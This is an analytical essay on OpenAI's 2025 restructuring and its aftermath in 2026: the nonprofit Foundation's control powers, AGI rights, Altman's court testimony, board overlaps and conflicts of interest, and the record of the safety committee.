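Nothing OpenAI has announced about the listing would alter the Foundation's powers. Those powers depend on the Foundation holding Class N stock, not on OpenAI Group staying private. The company would need the Foundation's consent to sell shares to the public if those shares can vote in director elections. However, the Foundation could agree to new terms as part of a listing, so Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive.

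Bracy, whose coalition had petitioned Bonta in 2025, was concerned about future shareholders and warned that the Foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still control the board. The Foundation would still control appointments, but without ordinary stock it would have no ordinary votes to cast against removing a director. Holders of two-thirds of the outside stock could then dismiss a director, instead of 90 percent.

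### Control of AGI

The nonprofit's biggest loss concerns AGI, which Altman had told the Senate was reserved for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's licence used to exclude AGI, so OpenAI could have built it and decided not to sell it. OpenAI Group can now sell AGI like any other product. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, until 2032, and can commercialise AGI independently.

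The SSC's powers continue after AGI arrives, so it could still hold back a system it considered unsafe. But OpenAI's mission is for AGI to benefit all of humanity, which also depends on who can use it, what they pay and who receives the profits. The Foundation has little power over those questions beyond choosing directors. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the change was "really dramatic". Not For Private Gain also expressed regret about it but accepted that nonprofit governance of AGI might be hard to reconcile with a public listing.

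Before the restructuring, OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The attorneys general required OpenAI Group to adopt the Charter as its principles, and a lawyer in Jennings's office called this one of the "key concessions". But the promise is not in the certificate, and according to Not For Private Gain, it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

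| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit | The PBC's board | OpenAI Group's board |
| Nonprofit's say over the company's board | Manages the business itself | A minority shareholder's vote | Sole right to appoint, shared right to remove |
| Safety decisions | Mission first | Mission balanced against other interests | Mission only, and the SSC can halt releases |
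| Other decisions | Mission first | Mission balanced against other interests | Mission balanced against other interests |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No separate right for the Foundation |
| What the attorneys general supervise | The whole business, through the nonprofit | A grant-making charity | The Foundation's use of its powers, and OpenAI's commitments |

Altman's phrase "nonprofit in control" and Taylor's statement that the nonprofit "remains in control" are both accurate about appointing directors and about safety. But Taylor's statement omits the nonprofit's loss of management-level control and of the governance of AGI, as did Altman's assurance in May that the nonprofit's control would not change.

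### The critics' verdict and OpenAI's reply

Most critics who had followed the negotiations thought the result was better than the December proposal but weaker than the original structure. Not For Private Gain called it "a substantial improvement" on the proposal but "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Whitmer thought it was "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". The newsletter Obsolete considered it a relative win on governance but an enormous loss on the profit caps. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told the newsletter it was better than he had expected.

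Others disagreed about how much had changed. Transformer considered the arrangement largely consistent with the status quo, which is too generous given how much of the business the nonprofit can no longer direct. Weissman of Public Citizen called the control "illusory" because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The nonprofit's board did try to assert itself when it fired Altman in 2023, but his return within days tends to support Weissman's view. He mainly objects that the people who hold these powers won't use them, and no wording in a certificate could fully answer that objection.

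In reply to critics, OpenAI says on its website that the nonprofit "has always" governed and controlled the for-profit and that the Foundation "continues to control" OpenAI Group. At an event after the recapitalization, a host for OpenAI told members of its online forum that the Foundation "governs" the company. Taylor offered more of an argument, writing that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation can indeed sell ordinary stock and spend the money without waiting for profits to exceed a cap. This suggests that the nonprofit gained something in the exchange, but it does not answer the critics' point that the nonprofit gave up much of its control.

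## How Altman has defended the nonprofit's oversight, and the record of 2026

Altman made his own version of the argument about resources under oath on May 12, 2026, while testifying in Musk's lawsuit in Oakland, California. Musk accused Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust by turning a charity into a business. He wanted about $150 billion in damages to go to charity, the new structure undone, and Altman and Brockman removed from their jobs.

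The court never decided whether the restructuring was lawful, so the outcome of Musk's lawsuit doesn't vindicate either his or Altman's account of the nonprofit. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on May 18, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the deadline for suing depended on facts the jury had settled.

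### "$200 billion into a nonprofit"

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that OpenAI could have raised its money from donors, and pointed out that Stanford had raised $3 billion. Altman replied, "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) quoted him. He was referring to the Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group, which had been worth about $130 billion at the recapitalization. His figure is plausible, because WIRED's *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* put the company's value at more than $850 billion, which would make a stake of 22 to 26 percent worth roughly $190 billion to $220 billion.

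The New York Times later obtained the Foundation's first tax filing since the recapitalization. The filing valued its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of that was stock, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to more shares, presumably the warrant that pays out if the share price rises tenfold. The nonprofit had begun that year with about $14 million on hand. It is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, so Altman's description of it as one of the largest in the world was, if anything, an understatement.

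Altman is surely right that donors would not have given the nonprofit $200 billion. In 2018 OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in donations and got just under $50 million, according to The Verge's live coverage of his testimony (Lopatto and Field, 2026). But donations are the wrong comparison for the 2025 restructuring, because the nonprofit already had a business and the right to all profits above the caps. Not For Private Gain could not tell whether the new stake was worth as much as what the nonprofit gave up, because OpenAI had disclosed neither the current caps nor the full terms of the warrant. The $200 billion is a good argument for having created a for-profit company in 2019, but it is little evidence of whether the nonprofit got a fair price in 2025.

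The Foundation has given away very little of its wealth so far. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. That was well above the $7.6 million in grants listed in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024. By the end of 2025, the nonprofit had held its new stock for only two months. In March 2026 the Foundation promised $1 billion over the following year, according to Fortune's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (2026). By December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to Ifeng (2026).

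The Foundation has no timetable for its much larger pledge of $25 billion, which is for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", meaning protection against the harms of AI. The law doesn't set one either. US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets each year, which would be around $8 billion here. The Foundation escapes that rule because it still qualifies as a public charity, for reasons that Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*

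The Foundation's say over what OpenAI builds comes from its Class N stock and its safety committee, not from its money, but Altman tends to conflate its wealth with its oversight. According to Lopatto and Field, he testified that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure because the Foundation had become so large. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) quoted him as saying he had done his best at every step "to maximize the value of the nonprofit". In both statements he defended the structure as a way to fund a charity, whereas in 2023 he had described it to the Senate as a safeguard.

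His answer about staff has the same gap. Molo asked why the nonprofit had gone so long without any full-time employees. Altman said its equity was hard to sell and it had lacked "access to assets and the ability to make grants until very recently". That is a mostly fair account of its grant-making, although it did make some grants in 2024. But until October 2025 the nonprofit was also supposed to be running OpenAI's business, so it had a reason to employ people who could check on the company, whether or not it could sell its equity.

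The nonprofit's wealth could even weaken its oversight, because restraining OpenAI could reduce that wealth. Taylor wrote in October 2025 that the nonprofit's stake would be worth more "the more OpenAI succeeds as a company". Altman made the same point optimistically in court, saying that "as OpenAI continues to do well, the nonprofit will do even better" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). But if holding back a model cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on its stock, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025.

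Two decent replies are that directors are not allowed to consider money when they decide questions of safety and security, and that a real catastrophe would cost the Foundation far more than a delay. Both are most convincing for severe risks. They are much less convincing for prices or lobbying, where the Foundation would lose money to provide a benefit spread thinly over everyone else.

### Would the directors dismiss Altman?

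Altman is chief executive of OpenAI Group and sits on its board and the OpenAI Foundation's. The Mendocino Voice reported that Molo said Altman was also chief executive of the Foundation. Other accounts of the testimony mention only his board seat, and in March 2026 the Foundation announced that its board was searching for an executive director. Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that Altman should be ineligible to lead the Foundation because its chief executive should be independent of the company it oversees.

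Molo asked Altman in court whether he would ever fire himself. According to Daily Journal, Altman answered, "I have no current plans to do so." Lopatto and Field reported that he added, "I've never thought about it before." The Mendocino Voice, which quotes the answer as "no present intent of doing so", reported that he first resisted the question for a while.

The question was effective in court but a poor test of the structure, because Altman has no vote on his own dismissal at OpenAI Group and only one of 11 votes on the Foundation's board. Whether the other directors would act against him matters much more, and the best evidence on that is still what happened in November 2023.

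Molo showed the jury texts from the weekend after Altman's firing, in which Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Bret Taylor discussed candidates for a new board who would suit all three of them, including Taylor. Altman replied that he had needed reassurance before coming back, and that the board that fired him had also appointed the new directors and rehired him. The old board did formally take those steps, but Altman also testified that he had made his return conditional on its leaving and on a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me".

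Altman was franker about this before the trial. In a podcast interview quoted in California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, he said that the board "had the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure". His point applies at least as strongly to the present structure, which makes him harder to remove and leaves that decision to directors who either joined after that failure or kept their seats through it.

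### Nine people on two boards

The OpenAI Foundation made three appointments in 2026. In July, it announced that David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, would join its board and OpenAI Group's. In September, it added Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021. Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, but he is only a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board, like Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee.

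That left 11 directors on the Foundation's board, including all nine of OpenAI Group's directors. If a simple majority of the Foundation's board were enough to replace some of the company's directors, Kolter and Christiano, the two who sit only on the Foundation's board, would need four of the other nine to vote with them. Those four would be removing colleagues or themselves.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because a separate charity board that met a few times a year and depended on management for information might learn of a problem too late to act. Directors who sit on both boards already know what the company is doing, and in an emergency they can act for both without waiting for one board to brief the other.

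The argument from information supports letting the Foundation's directors attend the company's board meetings, as Kolter and Christiano do as observers. They don't need a vote on the company's behalf or a duty to its shareholders to get that information. The argument from speed is better, although the SSC can already halt a release without the company's board.

Despite these benefits, serving on both boards creates a conflict that no director can fully avoid. A dual director owes loyalty to the charitable mission in Foundation meetings but has to weigh investors' interests in company meetings. When the Foundation and the company disagree about, for instance, how much research the company should share, nearly the same people are on both sides. Not For Private Gain expressed doubt that even conscientious directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the roles apart.

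The attorneys general tried to limit the problem. Dual directors must attend yearly training on their duties, most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent of management, and Altman may not sit on the company's audit, compensation or nominating committees. However, OpenAI Group's own board decides who counts as independent.

The memorandum also gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who serves only the Foundation, and Christiano's appointment met this condition. *OpenAI Report Card*, published for the restructuring's first anniversary by EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of California charities and labour groups that had petitioned Bonta, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The coalition firmly opposes the restructuring, but its count of two such directors out of 11 matches the Foundation's announcements. Its complaint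 that the appointment came at the last minute is less fair, since OpenAI had nearly seven weeks left.

Christiano's appointment also suggests that OpenAI wasn't looking for a compliant director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His appointment gives the SSC a second member with no duty to investors, but doesn't change the majority on the Foundation's board.

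### Altman's investments

Altman also defended his independence on financial grounds. He has no direct stake in OpenAI, but Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run. Molo raised this because Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning the indirect interest.

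His holdings in companies that do business with OpenAI are far larger. According to WIRED, he testified that he owned nearly $2 billion of Helion, a company that agreed in 2024 to sell power to OpenAI if its fusion technology works. He also had $600 million in the payments company Stripe, and investments in Reddit and the chipmaker Cerebras. He chaired Helion's board until shortly before the trial, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

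Altman answered that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate, leaving the boards of the companies involved to decide. Disclosure and recusal are the normal remedies, and if he did both, owning shares in a supplier is not in itself misconduct. EyesOnOpenAI went further, describing "a pattern of self-dealing". The investments it listed are broadly consistent with what he said in court, but they don't show that he steered any contract.

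Recusal takes away Altman's vote, but the employees who negotiate with Helion or Cerebras still work for him, and the directors who decide know which companies he has a stake in. Others sometimes have conflicts too. EyesOnOpenAI pointed to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, signed about two months after the California memorandum, and reported that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held stakes in the company. It also noted that Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. A board can easily handle one director's recusal, but when several directors have conflicts and there is almost no separate board above them, fewer people are left to make the decision, and hardly any of them answer only to the charity.

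### Has the Foundation used its powers?

There is no publicly known case of the Foundation or the SSC overruling OpenAI's management. This is hard to interpret. A committee with a veto may never need to use it openly, because managers drop or change plans they expect it to reject. There would also be no known case if the committee approved everything.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and further safety incidents followed. In early September the company released a new model, Astra, presumably with the SSC's approval. According to a translation published by InternetUA (2026), Kolter had by then not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's request for his view of the company's approach to safety.

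OpenAI also paused some of its training in August and September, but it is unclear whether the SSC or management ordered the pauses. They are therefore better evidence that the company can stop work when something goes wrong than that the Foundation can make it stop. If the SSC ordered them, they would be the strongest example so far of the structure working as Altman has described it, but management could have done the same at a company without a nonprofit above it.

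After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote to California's governor asking for stronger state rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. EyesOnOpenAI objected that the company's reforms remained voluntary. The state doesn't require them, but an order from the SSC would bind the company, and outsiders can't tell whether any of the reforms began as an SSC order.

The coalition's summary said OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but its own longer account spreads the closures over roughly two years, and OpenAI closed at least two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024. The coalition also cited Not For Private Gain's doubts about whether the SSC had enough staff. Those doubts date from November 2025, when Not For Private Gain warned that part-time directors could not realistically supervise a company of thousands without full-time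 help. The warning was sensible, but it is not evidence of what the committee did in 2026.

Christiano's position may provide a clearer test. In November he said of the labs' work on improving AI algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He was speaking for himself and has one vote on the SSC, and it is uncertain whether the committee's authority covers research as well as releases. Still, a member of the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety now publicly opposes a kind of work that OpenAI and its rivals do.

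Outsiders would need the committee's records to learn whether it has ever pressed such an objection. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to require the SSC to write down its reasons at the time of each important decision, such as a release, and show that it had considered only the mission. Bonta's office is now investigating the Hugging Face incident and is better placed than anyone else outside OpenAI to ask for the committee's records.
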